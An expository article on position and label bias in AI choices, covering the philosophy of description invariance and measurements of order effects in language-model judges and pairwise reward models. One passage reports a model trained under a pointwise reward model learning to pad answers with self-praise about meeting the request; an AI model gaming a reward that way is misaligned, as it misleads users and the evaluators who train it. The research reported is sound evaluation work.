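# When an AI's choices should not depend on how options are ordered or named

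## What it means for a choice to ignore order and labels

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. People now also use these models to choose between answers to a question, job candidates, products, or pieces of software that could do the same task. The model usually receives the options as a list, each with a letter, number or name. Models often choose differently when someone reorders the list or changes the letters, even though the options are the same. When an option's place in the list causes the change, researchers call this an order effect, or position bias. They commonly treat it as a fault to measure and remove, which is right for some tasks but wrong for others. Telling these tasks apart requires a few definitions.

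Suppose that a user has 400 gigabytes of files and asks a model for the cheapest backup plan that will hold them. The model might see the plans in either of these orders:

| Position | Letter | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Basalt: 200 GB, $3 a month | Garnet: 2,000 GB, $10 a month |
| 2 | B | Cobalt: 500 GB, $5 a month | Basalt: 200 GB, $3 a month |
| 3 | C | Garnet: 2,000 GB, $10 a month | Cobalt: 500 GB, $5 a month |

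The *content* of an option is what the option is or does, here the storage and the price. Its *position* is its place in the list. A *label* is whatever identifies the option, and each of these plans has two, a letter and a name. Between the two lists, the 500-gigabyte plan keeps its content and name but moves from second position to third, and its letter changes from B to C. The seller could swap the names and sell 500 gigabytes for $5 as "Garnet", and the user would get the same service. In an ordinary list the first option is always A, so a researcher who only reorders the options cannot tell whether a model favors the first position or the letter A. To find out, the researcher has to keep the order fixed and change the letters, for example to C, A, B.

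An *arbitrary relabeling* is a change of order or labels that gives the chooser no information about the options' content. Write λ for a presentation, meaning a full assignment of positions, letters and names to the options on the menu, and P(x | λ) for the probability that the chooser takes option x when it sees that presentation. The choice has the property of *invariance* if

P(x | λ) = P(x | λ′)

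for every option x and every two presentations λ and λ′ that differ only by an arbitrary relabeling.

Under the definition, the model must choose the same option whatever its letter, so its written answer has to change when that letter changes. The right plan is B in the first list and C in the second. A model that replies "B" both times chooses a plan with enough storage from the first list and one with too little from the second.

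The definition also concerns the probabilities of a model's choices, not single replies. Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For example, a model might buy the 200, 500 and 2,000-gigabyte plans with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, whatever order they are listed in. This model is invariant to order, yet two independent runs agree only 54% of the time (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01). A single pair of runs that differ when the order changes is therefore weak evidence of an order effect. A researcher needs many runs in each order, or access to the model's probabilities.

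### When order or a name carries information

An option's position or label sometimes carries information about the option. A search engine puts the pages it rates most relevant at the top, so first place is evidence about the page, and shuffling the results would destroy that evidence. A software maker who presets one option as the default may have chosen the one that suits most users. A brand name can be evidence of workmanship. A model that gives some weight to these cues is using that information.

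The psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects* that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to quote a research team's success rate if the team impresses them than if it seems incompetent, even when the record is the same. A listener who hears "success rate" can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team, which the number alone does not show. Sher and McKenzie were writing about descriptions, such as beef being 75% lean or 25% fat, but their argument also applies to order, because whoever writes a list chooses its order.

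The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, uses two cases to work out when a new description justifies a new verdict. In the first, a history student admires Cicero's speeches and thinks little of Tully's, unaware that both names belong to one man. He lacks a fact but is not incoherent, since for him the names stand for two bodies of work. In the second, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" rather than "the yellow one". Her ignorance does not excuse this, because she has worn the dress and the name adds nothing about how it fits. On Fisher's test, a new verdict is justified only if the chooser does not know that the object and its context are the same, thinks that they may differ in some property, and would be right to judge differently if they did.

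Whether a chooser should ignore the order of a list depends on what the chooser knows, not on what the experimenter knows. If an experimenter secretly shuffles a list, the order is meaningless, but a model trained on many lists with the best item at the top may still have reasonable grounds for favoring the first item. Telling the model that the order is random removes those grounds. A cue such as order should also count for less as the chooser learns more about the options. A model that has seen only the titles of ten search results can learn something from their rank, but a model that has read all ten pages learns almost nothing more from it.

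### Why one problem should get one answer

Invariance requires that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. When order and labels carry no information, changing them changes only the representation, so the preference should stay the same. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the main assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, by how hard they are to dispute. Many theorists had rejected cancellation, the rule that a chooser should disregard any state of the world in which all the options turn out the same. Some had rejected transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. None had rejected invariance, which philosophers now call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman observe that theorists assume it without stating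 it because it is so basic. A theory that represents an option by its outcomes and their probabilities has no term for which option came first.

People often break this rule. In one experiment, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years; of 100 radiation patients, all survive the treatment, and 22 are alive after five years. Given these survival figures, 18% of respondents favored radiation, compared with 44% when the experimenters gave the same figures as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

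Another of their experiments shows that violating invariance can leave people with an option they themselves consider worse. In it, 150 people faced two decisions at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 in the first, and chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750 in the second. The 73% who made both choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better either way. When respondents saw the combined figures, they always chose the better pair.

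Tversky and Kahneman let the decision maker judge, on reflection, whether two descriptions fit the same problem. Fisher objects that comparing two descriptions side by side is a different task from judging one alone, and that people may read the words differently in the two settings. For example, "He made 40% of his shots" can mean "at least 40%" when it stands by itself. This seems a fair point about framing, but it applies much less to lists that differ only in order, because each option's description is the same in both lists, and a chooser who knows that someone shuffled the list has little to reinterpret.

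In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) applies this standard to language models. Andrews proposes stating a choice problem formally, writing several versions of it in different words or a different word order, and counting any resulting inconsistency against the model. The test needs no correct answers because it only compares the model's replies with each other. Andrews stresses that it therefore cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong. For example, a model that buys the most expensive backup plan in every order would pass.

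### Options that differ only in their labels

Invariance has a surprising consequence when the options are interchangeable. Suppose three shops sell the same 500-gigabyte plan at the same price and on the same terms, and the model sees three identical descriptions labeled A, B and C. Let q(A), q(B) and q(C) be the probabilities of its three possible answers.

If we now reassign the letters among the shops, the model's input stays the same because the descriptions are identical, so q(A), q(B) and q(C) don't change. But a shop whose letter changes from A to B now makes the sale with probability q(B) instead of q(A). Invariance requires each shop's probability to stay the same under every reassignment, so q(A) = q(B) = q(C). Since the three add up to one, each is 1/3. With n shops, each is 1/n.

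A deterministic model always gives the same reply to the same text, so it puts probability one on a single letter and zero on the others. It cannot meet the condition, because only a label or a position can have determined which shop it chose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for games in which two players win by naming the same action, or by naming different ones. It defines a neutral strategy as one that does not depend on how the actions are labeled, and the only such strategy gives every action the same probability.

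The result applies to options that relabeling can swap without changing the set, not to options that merely have equal value. In *Rationality as Conformity*, Hosni and Paris (2005) study an agent that must select one row of zeros and ones from a set, hoping that a like-minded agent elsewhere selects the same row. The order of the columns means nothing, so they impose a condition called Renaming. If the columns are shuffled, the selected rows must be the same as before, with their columns shuffled in the same way. From the rows 0001, 0100, 0110, 1111 and 0010, the rule "take the row with the most ones" selects 1111 without randomness. It satisfies Renaming because shuffling columns does not change the number of ones in a row. But swapping the two middle columns turns 0100 and 0010 into each other and leaves the set as a whole unchanged. No rule that satisfies Renaming can keep one of these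 rows and drop the other, so an agent that has narrowed the set to those two can only select at random.

So a model that likes a red mug and a blue mug equally well can always take the red one, in any order and under any letters. It has broken the tie by content. Only when the content offers nothing to go on does a label-blind chooser have to randomize. (Even a coin toss uses labels in a sense, since someone must first decide which shop goes with heads. If the coin is fair, that decision changes neither shop's chance.)

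### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 philosophical paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, describes how shoppers take items from supermarket shelves without tossing coins. As Sunstein explains the distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason favors one option over another. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of someone who may take one candy from a bowl of seemingly identical ones and would rather have one than none. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* explicitly distinguishes picking from a formal lottery. Someone who reaches into the bowl need not give every candy an equal chance.

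The objects need not be identical either. Pettigrew, in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, points out that they may differ in ways that don't affect their value or that the shopper doesn't know about. Someone who faces rows of near-identical soup cans can adopt a standing rule of taking the left-hand one, which avoids dithering and perhaps takes less effort than randomizing. This rule breaks invariance, because if the left-hand can is swapped with another, the shopper takes the other can instead. The shopper loses nothing by this, but an observer who inferred a preference for the can taken would be mistaken. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser raised this as an objection to the theory of revealed preference, under which what people take shows what they prefer.

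A chooser can be influenced by order and still be consistent. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, propose two consistency axioms for a person who meets options one after another in a list. They prove that the axioms describe exactly those people who have a preference ranking and always take the first, or always the last, of their top-ranked options. Position then matters only for *tie-breaking*, which means choosing between options the person values equally. In *preference distortion*, which is harmful, order or labels make the chooser take an option it otherwise ranks lower. For example, a model breaks a tie when it buys from the first of three identical shops, but its preference is distorted if the listing order leads it to buy a 200-gigabyte storage plan that is too small for the user's files.

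Randomizing is not always the safer habit. *Randomization vs. Selection* (*Management Science*, 2010) distinguishes indifference from noncomparability, where a person has no judgment about which option is better. For example, someone might be unable to compare a job in Oslo with a job in Lisbon, even if the Lisbon employer adds a small raise. If she holds the Lisbon offer with the raise, one coin toss could move her to the Oslo job, and a second could move her to the Lisbon offer without the raise. Each toss seems harmless, but she has lost the raise. The paper shows that a person can avoid such losses by deliberately selecting an option.

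It doesn't matter to anyone which can of soup someone takes home. But it matters to the three shops if a million customers use the same model and it always answers "A". Pettigrew makes a similar point about courts. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the presumption of innocence breaks the tie in the defendant's favor, and it would be unjust to let judges break it using some irrelevant factor.

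An order or label effect in a particular case therefore raises three questions:

1. Does it override a real preference, so that the chooser ends up with an option it otherwise ranks lower?
2. If it only breaks ties, does the way the chooser breaks them affect anyone, such as a seller or a job candidate?
3. Does success depend on what other agents choose? Hosni and Paris describe a man who has to leave his car keys in his office for his wife to find. Many spots would hold the keys equally well, but he needs the one where she will look, and a table by the door may be the best spot purely because of where it stands.

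## Language-model judges that compare two answers in both orders

A *language-model judge* is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Developers use judges to rank new models and to pick the best of several drafts, because human readers are slower and cost far more. Usually the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one. Many judges change their verdict when the evaluator swaps the order of the two answers.

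### The swap test

An evaluator can check for this by asking twice. For a question with two answers, X and Y:

1. Show the judge the question with X as answer A and Y as answer B, and record which letter it names.
2. In a fresh conversation, so that the judge cannot see its first verdict, show the same question with Y as answer A and X as answer B.
3. Turn the letters back into answers and see whether the same answer won both times.

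A judge that replies "A" and then "B" has chosen X twice, and passes. A judge that replies "A" both times has chosen X and then Y, and fails. (As with any reordered list, a failure may come from the position or the letter.)

Here are invented results for 100 pairs of answers:

| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 42 | Same answer wins |
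| Y | Y | 30 | Same answer wins |
| X | Y | 21 | First answer wins both times |
| Y | X | 7 | Second answer wins both times |

*Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders, here (42 + 30)/100, or 72%. It shows how often the judge's choice survives a change of order, but not which position the judge favors. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures that with a score called *preference fairness*. Let p be the number of pairs in which the answer shown first wins both times, and r the number in which the answer shown second does. The raw score weights each count by its share of the reversals, r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r), which simplifies to r − p. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a scale from −1, for a judge that always picks the answer shown first, to 1, for one that always picks the answer shown second. In the table the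 score is (7 − 21)/100 = −0.14, a moderate lean toward the answer shown first. Order can still affect a judge that scores zero. If the 28 reversals were split 14 and 14, the judge would score zero but still contradict itself in 28% of pairs.

Some reversals may be random. A judge that ignores order but picks X over Y with probability 0.7 will fail the swap test 42% of the time, but on average those failures will favor each position equally often. If the odds were even, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries, so the invented judge probably does favor the first answer.

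Shi and colleagues also measure randomness directly, with *repetition stability*. They send the judge the same prompt several times, take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and average this over prompts. A judge that chooses "A" in nine of ten runs scores 0.9 on that prompt.

### Judges that repeat themselves and still follow position

Shi and colleagues ran 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families through more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 kinds of task, taken from MT-Bench (open-ended questions) and DevBench (software development). Most judges had a repetition stability, or consistency when the same prompt was repeated, above 0.85, so their reversals were not mainly noise. On MT-Bench, the best judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the same winner in both orders for 82% of pairs, while the worst,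 Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro, did so for 57%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku did so for only 23%. Its preference fairness score there was 0.75, which means nearly all its reversals favored the second answer.

The identity of the judge, the kind of task and the model that wrote the answer all predicted how consistently a judge chose the same answer in both orders and which position it favored. The length of the question and answers had little effect. The favored position could vary even for the same judge, as GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned toward the first answer on DevBench. Weaker judges became less consistent when they compared more answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% with two answers to 34% with three.

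Those judges are now old, but *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April of that year. It measures position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, over both orders. (In the invented table, the first answer wins 114 of 200 verdicts, or 57%, so the bias is 0.07.) On MT-Bench, the bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger judges tend to do better, but not reliably. Norman, Rivera and Hughes switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4, and those models might score differently with it on.

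The study's most useful result is that a judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still have a large position bias. Sixteen of the judges also evaluated the same items several times. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself more than any other judge, scoring 0.992 for repeatability, but it also had the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had a position bias of 0.125. An evaluator who checked only repeatability would have rated both among the best judges.

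Repeating a prompt cannot reveal position bias because it keeps the order fixed. If X comes first in every run, it gets any advantage of first place every time. A judge that always answers "A" has perfect repetition stability but a position consistency of zero.

Making a judge less random can strengthen its bias toward one position. Evaluators often set temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, to zero to get repeatable results, as Norman and colleagues did. If a judge finds two answers about equally good and picks the first with probability 0.6, two runs in the same order agree only 52% of the time. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its most likely verdict, so the runs always agree and it always picks whichever answer comes first.

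Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured the same mechanism for prompt wording. When they lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, but the variation caused by rewording the prompt rose almost fivefold. Similarly, a majority vote over many runs that all use one order removes the randomness but not the bias.

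### Close answers and clear winners

The size of the order effect depends heavily on how much the two answers differ. In a thread introducing a new benchmark, Lech Mazur (2026) reported results for judges that compared two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders and could decline to name a winner. Among pairs where a judge named a winner both times, the median model switched its choice in 45% when the order was reversed. The highest rate was 66%, for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale when it came first. Mistral Large 3 instead favored the second story.

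A judge that tossed a coin would reverse itself in 50% of pairs, and no judge that ignores order can be expected to exceed that rate. The median of 45% is therefore close to chance, and the order of the answers must account for part of GPT-5.4's 66%. Judges can also decline to choose, which makes their reversal rates harder to compare. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20%, but gave usable verdicts on only 55% of the pairs.

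Answer order can matter much less when one answer is plainly right. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In one version, the models could read a passage that contained the answer. Four of the five then scored between 91% and 93% whether the correct answer came first or second. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 94% when the correct answer came first and 85% when it came second. Without the passage, Llama's scores were 66% and 29%.

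The same authors also tested the models on pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. One reply in each pair had succeeded. All five models picked that reply more often when it came second. Gemma 3 12B picked it 82% of the time in second place and 30% in first. The authors suggest that the models may have learned this from online arguments, where a stronger reply often follows and rebuts a weaker one. Using order this way would make sense in a real thread, but here the experimenters set the order themselves, so it gave no information about which reply was better.

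Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rises with the quality gap between answers, but some of this correlation comes from how they define the gap. They infer it from the judge's own verdicts and count each reversal as a tie. A judge that reversed itself on every pair would therefore give both sides a win rate of 50%, and so a gap of zero, even if one side's answers were far better. Labruna and colleagues avoid this problem because they vary the difficulty themselves, by adding or removing the passage.

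### Separating quality from position

A simple statistical model accounts for both the near-identical stories and the clear questions. Statisticians have long used the Bradley–Terry model to turn pairwise results, such as chess games, into scores. Each answer gets a score s, and the difference between two scores sets the odds that one beats the other. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b for order, one for each judge:

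log-odds that the first answer wins = s(first) − s(second) + b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. The judge favors the first answer if b is positive and the second if b is negative.

Suppose X beats Y in 97% of runs when X comes first and in 35% when X comes second. The log-odds that X wins are the score difference plus the order term b when X comes first (3.48), and the score difference minus b when X comes second (−0.62). Half the sum of these log-odds, 1.43, is the score difference, and half their difference, 2.05, is b. Without the order term, X would win 81% of the time. The judge therefore rates X clearly higher but still usually picks Y when Y comes first.

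Generally, a judge that always gives its likeliest verdict will reverse itself when the answers are swapped if their scores differ by less than the size of b. This happens with nearly identical stories but not with well-supported correct answers. In the previous section's terms, order breaks ties but also causes preference distortion, because it overrides every preference weaker than b.

Averaging the two orders gives X a win rate of 66%, which is too low but still above half. Cai and colleagues prove that under this model the average always favors the answer with the higher score, and always understates by how much. Because it shrinks some gaps more than others, averaged win rates generally do not fit any single set of scores exactly, although the error may be small. An evaluator who only wants the winner of each pair can average, while one who wants to know how far apart the answers are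 should estimate b. (Lists of more than two answers have more orders to average over, which a later section takes up.)

Estimating b requires comparisons that separate it from the models' scores. Suppose an evaluator compares ten new models with one older model and always puts the new model's answer first. If the new models win often, they may be better, or the judge may favor whichever answer comes first. More data of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations, because adding 1 to both b and the older model's score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Showing even one pair in both orders makes it possible to tell them apart.

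A loop of comparisons can also separate b from quality. If X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the three log-odds add up to 3b, because each score is added once and subtracted once. More generally, as you go round a loop, each comparison counts as +1 if the answer you are leaving came first and −1 if it came second. Cai and colleagues show that, provided the comparisons link all the answers together, b can be separated from quality exactly when some loop has a nonzero total. (A pair shown in both orders is a loop of two.) If new models always come first and old ones always second, every loop adds up to zero, so b can't be separated from quality however many models there are.

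Position bias is easier to isolate than most other biases because an evaluator can change an answer's position without changing the answer. An answer's length, however, stays the same in every comparison, so if a judge favors long answers, its verdicts look exactly as they would if those answers were better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that pairwise comparisons alone, however many there are, cannot separate a bias toward length from a difference in quality. An evaluator needs outside evidence, such as trusted human labels or the same content written at two lengths.

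The model assumes that each judge has one fixed b, but a real judge's b can vary. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a similar term for three judges on a summarization benchmark and gets −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean a bias toward the second answer. But Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer. A judge's b on one task is a poor guide to its b on another, so evaluators should measure it again on the material they mean to judge.

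### Why a judge should ignore position

When an evaluator asks a judge which of two answers is better, people read the verdict as a fact about the answers and use it to decide which model to buy or release. The evaluator chose the order, often by a coin toss or by which file loaded first, so an answer's position is unrelated to its quality. If the verdict changes with the order, it depends partly on that arbitrary choice.

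The earlier defenses of paying attention to order are weak here, because nobody ranked these two answers beforehand and the judge has read both in full. A judge could still be excused if it hasn't been told that the order is arbitrary. The evaluator can tell it, but Labruna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 favored the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second regardless of the instructions. But if the second text was written as a reply to the first, as in a debate, the order is part of what the judge has to assess, and swapping the texts would change the question.

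When two answers are equally good, a judge can satisfy invariance by declaring a tie, which is the same verdict in both orders. This also avoids the problem of the three identical shops, because the judge does not have to pick a winner.

Reversals between near-equal answers arguably do little harm, since a user who gets either of two equally good email drafts is served about as well. Yagubyan's results give this some support. He gave two judges 29 questions with closely matched answers, which they scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average when they rated each answer alone. When asked to compare the answers, the judges still named winners, and GPT-4o-mini gave most of its 50 verdicts to the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions.

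A judge's preference for the first answer can distort the total even if it only decides close calls. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on 1,000 questions. On 600 questions one answer is clearly better, and each model wins 300. On the other 400 the answers are close, and the judge picks whichever comes first. If the evaluator always puts the newer model's answer first, none of those 400 verdicts is a serious mistake, but they all favor the newer model. It wins 700 of the 1,000 comparisons and appears to be far ahead.

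Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on real verdicts from five order-sensitive judges, using three benchmarks that also have human preferences. They kept nearly all the comparisons in one order and swapped only 5%. A ranking method that pooled the judges and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting the human preferences, while methods that included a term for order stayed accurate.

Randomizing the order, or using both orders, removes the unfair advantage, and the newer model in the example goes back to about 500 wins. But this does not recover everything. Suppose now that the newer model's answers really are slightly better on all 400 close questions. A judge that followed those small differences would give it 700 wins. The biased judge still gives it about 500, because the position of the answers decides every close question. Competing models are often close in quality, so small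 differences are just what a ranking has to detect. (The same losses carry over to any model that a developer trains on the judge's verdicts.)

When a judge's preference reverses after the answers are swapped, evaluators often count the result as a tie. This is reasonable, but it affects the results. Feng and colleagues examined how lowering a Qwen judge's temperature changed its accuracy, using votes balanced across the two orders. The lower temperature produced more tied votes. The estimated effect on accuracy differed by almost ten percentage points depending on whether they counted ties as abstentions or settled them with a fair coin flip.

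Position bias can also distort research on other biases, such as whether models favor text they wrote themselves. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between these and descriptions written by people, seeing each pair in both orders. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data. In the runs that recorded position, models chose the same position both times on a median of 40% of items, and on 84% in one run.

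Position bias was enough to create false results for individual models. On product descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to undervalue its own writing, choosing it over the human text 19.5 percentage points less often than the other models did. But position had decided 72% of Llama's choices about that writing, compared with 26% of the other models' choices, and this pulled Llama's figure toward 50%. Among the items where a model chose the same text in both orders, Llama picked its own writing 2 points more often than the other models picked it. Mixtral 8x22B appeared to prefer its own text by 12 points, but this preference shrank to almost nothing under the same restriction. Over the whole experiment, Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own writing beyond the preference for model-written text that all five models shared, though the data could not rule out an effect of up to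 about 4 points.

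## Reward models whose verdict depends on which answer comes first

Developers use judges to train models as well as to rank them. A *reward model* is a model whose scores or verdicts are used to train another model. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model grades them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times without a person checking each verdict, so an order effect can affect training before anyone notices it.

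### Scoring answers alone or side by side

A *pointwise* reward model reads the prompt and one answer, then scores the answer. To compare two answers, a developer runs the model on each and sees which score is higher. The order of the answers can't affect the result because the model scores each one separately. A *pairwise* reward model reads both answers at once and picks the better one, so their order can affect its verdict, as it affects other judges.

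Many pointwise models output only a number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that developers make them by adding a small output layer to a language model. Developers often train these models on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, so that the preferred answer scores higher. A *generative* reward model instead writes text, such as a critique followed by a verdict. People can read its reasons, and a developer can run it several times and take the majority verdict. Pairwise reward models are often generative, but pointwise ones can be too.

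Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a pairwise and a pointwise generative reward model on the same data, starting from the same small Llama model. The pointwise model reasons in writing and then scores an answer from 0 to 10. On about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, swapping the order of the answers changed the pairwise model's verdict on 37% of pairs, while the pointwise model gave both answers the same score on 9%. The pointwise model was right on 54% of pairs, and the pairwise model was right in both orders on 39%.

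This comparison favors the pointwise version, because a pairwise verdict that flips is still right in one of the two orders. With ties broken at random, the pointwise version would be right about 58.5% of the time on this test, about the same as the pairwise version's average of 58.8% over the two orders. But a tie shows the developer that the model can't separate the answers, whereas a pairwise model given the answers in only one order usually picks a winner anyway.

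Scoring each answer separately also leaves other biases in place. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write, once with a pointwise reward model and once with a pairwise one. On creative writing, the pointwise reward model picked the preferred text more often (65% of pairs, against 57.5%). Yet the model trained on its scores learned to pad its work with explanations of how well it had met the request, which took up 22% of the average response's length, compared with 4% under the pairwise reward model. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise design may not account for the whole difference.

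### What an order effect does to training

A pairwise reward model grades an answer only by comparing it with another. Jia and colleagues pick that other answer at random from those the model in training has just written for the same prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer the model gives when it always picks its most likely next word. Either way, researchers must decide which answer to show the reward model first.

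Suppose that a reward model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when that answer comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the trained model's answer always comes second, it wins 60% of the comparisons in which it is better. When it is worse, the better answer comes first and wins 90% of the time, which leaves 10% for the trained model. The other rows of this table follow in the same way:

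| Place of the trained model's answer | Wins when better | Wins when worse | Win rate if it is better half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Always second | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Random | 75% | 25% | 50% |

When the order is random, a better answer wins 75% of the time and a worse one 25%. With a reward model that ignored order and was always 90% accurate, the figures would be 90% and 10%. Order dependence therefore weakens the signal, but the signal still favors better answers.

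With a fixed order, the measured win rate depends on the position of the answers as well as their quality. The last column describes one model that writes the better answer exactly half the time, but appears well ahead when its answers come first and well behind when they come second. To reach a measured 50%, it would have to write the better answer 80% of the time if its answers came second, but only 20% of the time if they came first. A developer who plans to stop training once the model matches an older one could therefore stop far too early or far too late.

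Answer order affects the direction of training less. In every row, a better answer wins 50 percentage points more often than a worse one. Some common algorithms also subtract the average reward for a prompt, which cancels any bonus shared by all answers to that prompt.

An order effect does more damage when position correlates with something the model can learn. Suppose a developer pairs answers from a large model and a small one, always lists the large model's answer first, and trains a third model on the reward model's verdicts. If the reward model favors the first answer, the large model's answers win too often, and the third model learns to copy the large model's habits, including the bad ones. Randomizing the order removes the correlation. A model in training can learn to write longer answers if the reward model favors length, but it can't choose where its answer appears.

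### How strongly reward models follow order

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of mathematical proofs. One proof in each pair is objectively correct and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The other is wrong. It might use the wrong assumption, justify a bad step in a confident comment, or consist of Python code that proves nothing.

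Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model in the test, picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. Claude had helped create the wrong proofs, which may have affected its score. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built to write Lean proofs, picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. A developer who always listed the correct proof first would have rated DeepSeek-Prover above Claude.

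Some of these reversals may be random, since the models sampled their replies. Claude chose the first proof both times on 25% of pairs and the second proof both times on 10%, so noise could explain a fair part of its inconsistency. Noise can't explain the prover's inconsistency, because the prover chose the first proof both times on more than 85% of pairs and the second both times on fewer than 1%. If the order were random, the correct proof would win 77% of Claude's comparisons, about the same as in the invented example. It would win only 52% of the prover's, so the prover's signal would still favor correct proofs on average but would be almost useless.

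Xu and colleagues tested several pairwise reward models with each pair of answers in the dataset's original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. On a benchmark of answers to prompts with explicit instructions, such as format requirements, a reward model called RRM-7B was 29.6% accurate in one fixed order and 75.8% accurate in the other. In random order it was 51.0% accurate, or about chance. On a set of chat answers, where RRM-7B was more accurate overall, its accuracy was 74% in one fixed order and 82% in the other.

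Xu and colleagues' own reward model, Rubric-ARM, writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then checks both answers against it. Its accuracy on the prompts with explicit instructions stayed between 70.8% and 71.8% in all three arrangements.

A reward model's accuracy can stay nearly the same when the answers are swapped even if many of its verdicts change. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, yet it changed its verdict on 44% of pairs. The initial order of each pair was random, so favoring one position helped on some pairs and hurt on others. Comparing accuracy before and after a swap reveals this bias only if the dataset usually puts the better answer in the same position. RRM-7B's large change in accuracy shows that its test dataset did so. Rubric-ARM's steady accuracy on that dataset is therefore good evidence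 that it doesn't strongly favor one position overall, though it could still change its verdicts on individual pairs in ways that cancel out.

Reward models for video can also depend on order. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) built two that compare the visual quality of a pair of videos. When the order of expert-labeled pairs was swapped, the version that only names winners changed its preference on 16% of pairs, the version that first writes out its reasoning on 21%, and UniRM, an existing reward model, on 30%. Writing out the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a verdict less dependent on order.

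### Randomizing the order

A developer can shuffle the answers in the reward model's training data. If the better answer came first in most training pairs, the model could score well by favoring the first answer, and a balanced order removes this shortcut. Xu and colleagues shuffled the answers when they trained Rubric-ARM and say that this greatly reduced its position bias. Across six benchmarks, the gap between Rubric-ARM's highest and lowest accuracy in the three arrangements averaged 1.3 points, compared with 22 for RRM-7B. The criteria that Rubric-ARM writes may matter as much as the shuffling, since the gap averaged only 2.5 points for an earlier model that also wrote criteria but had no reinforcement learning.

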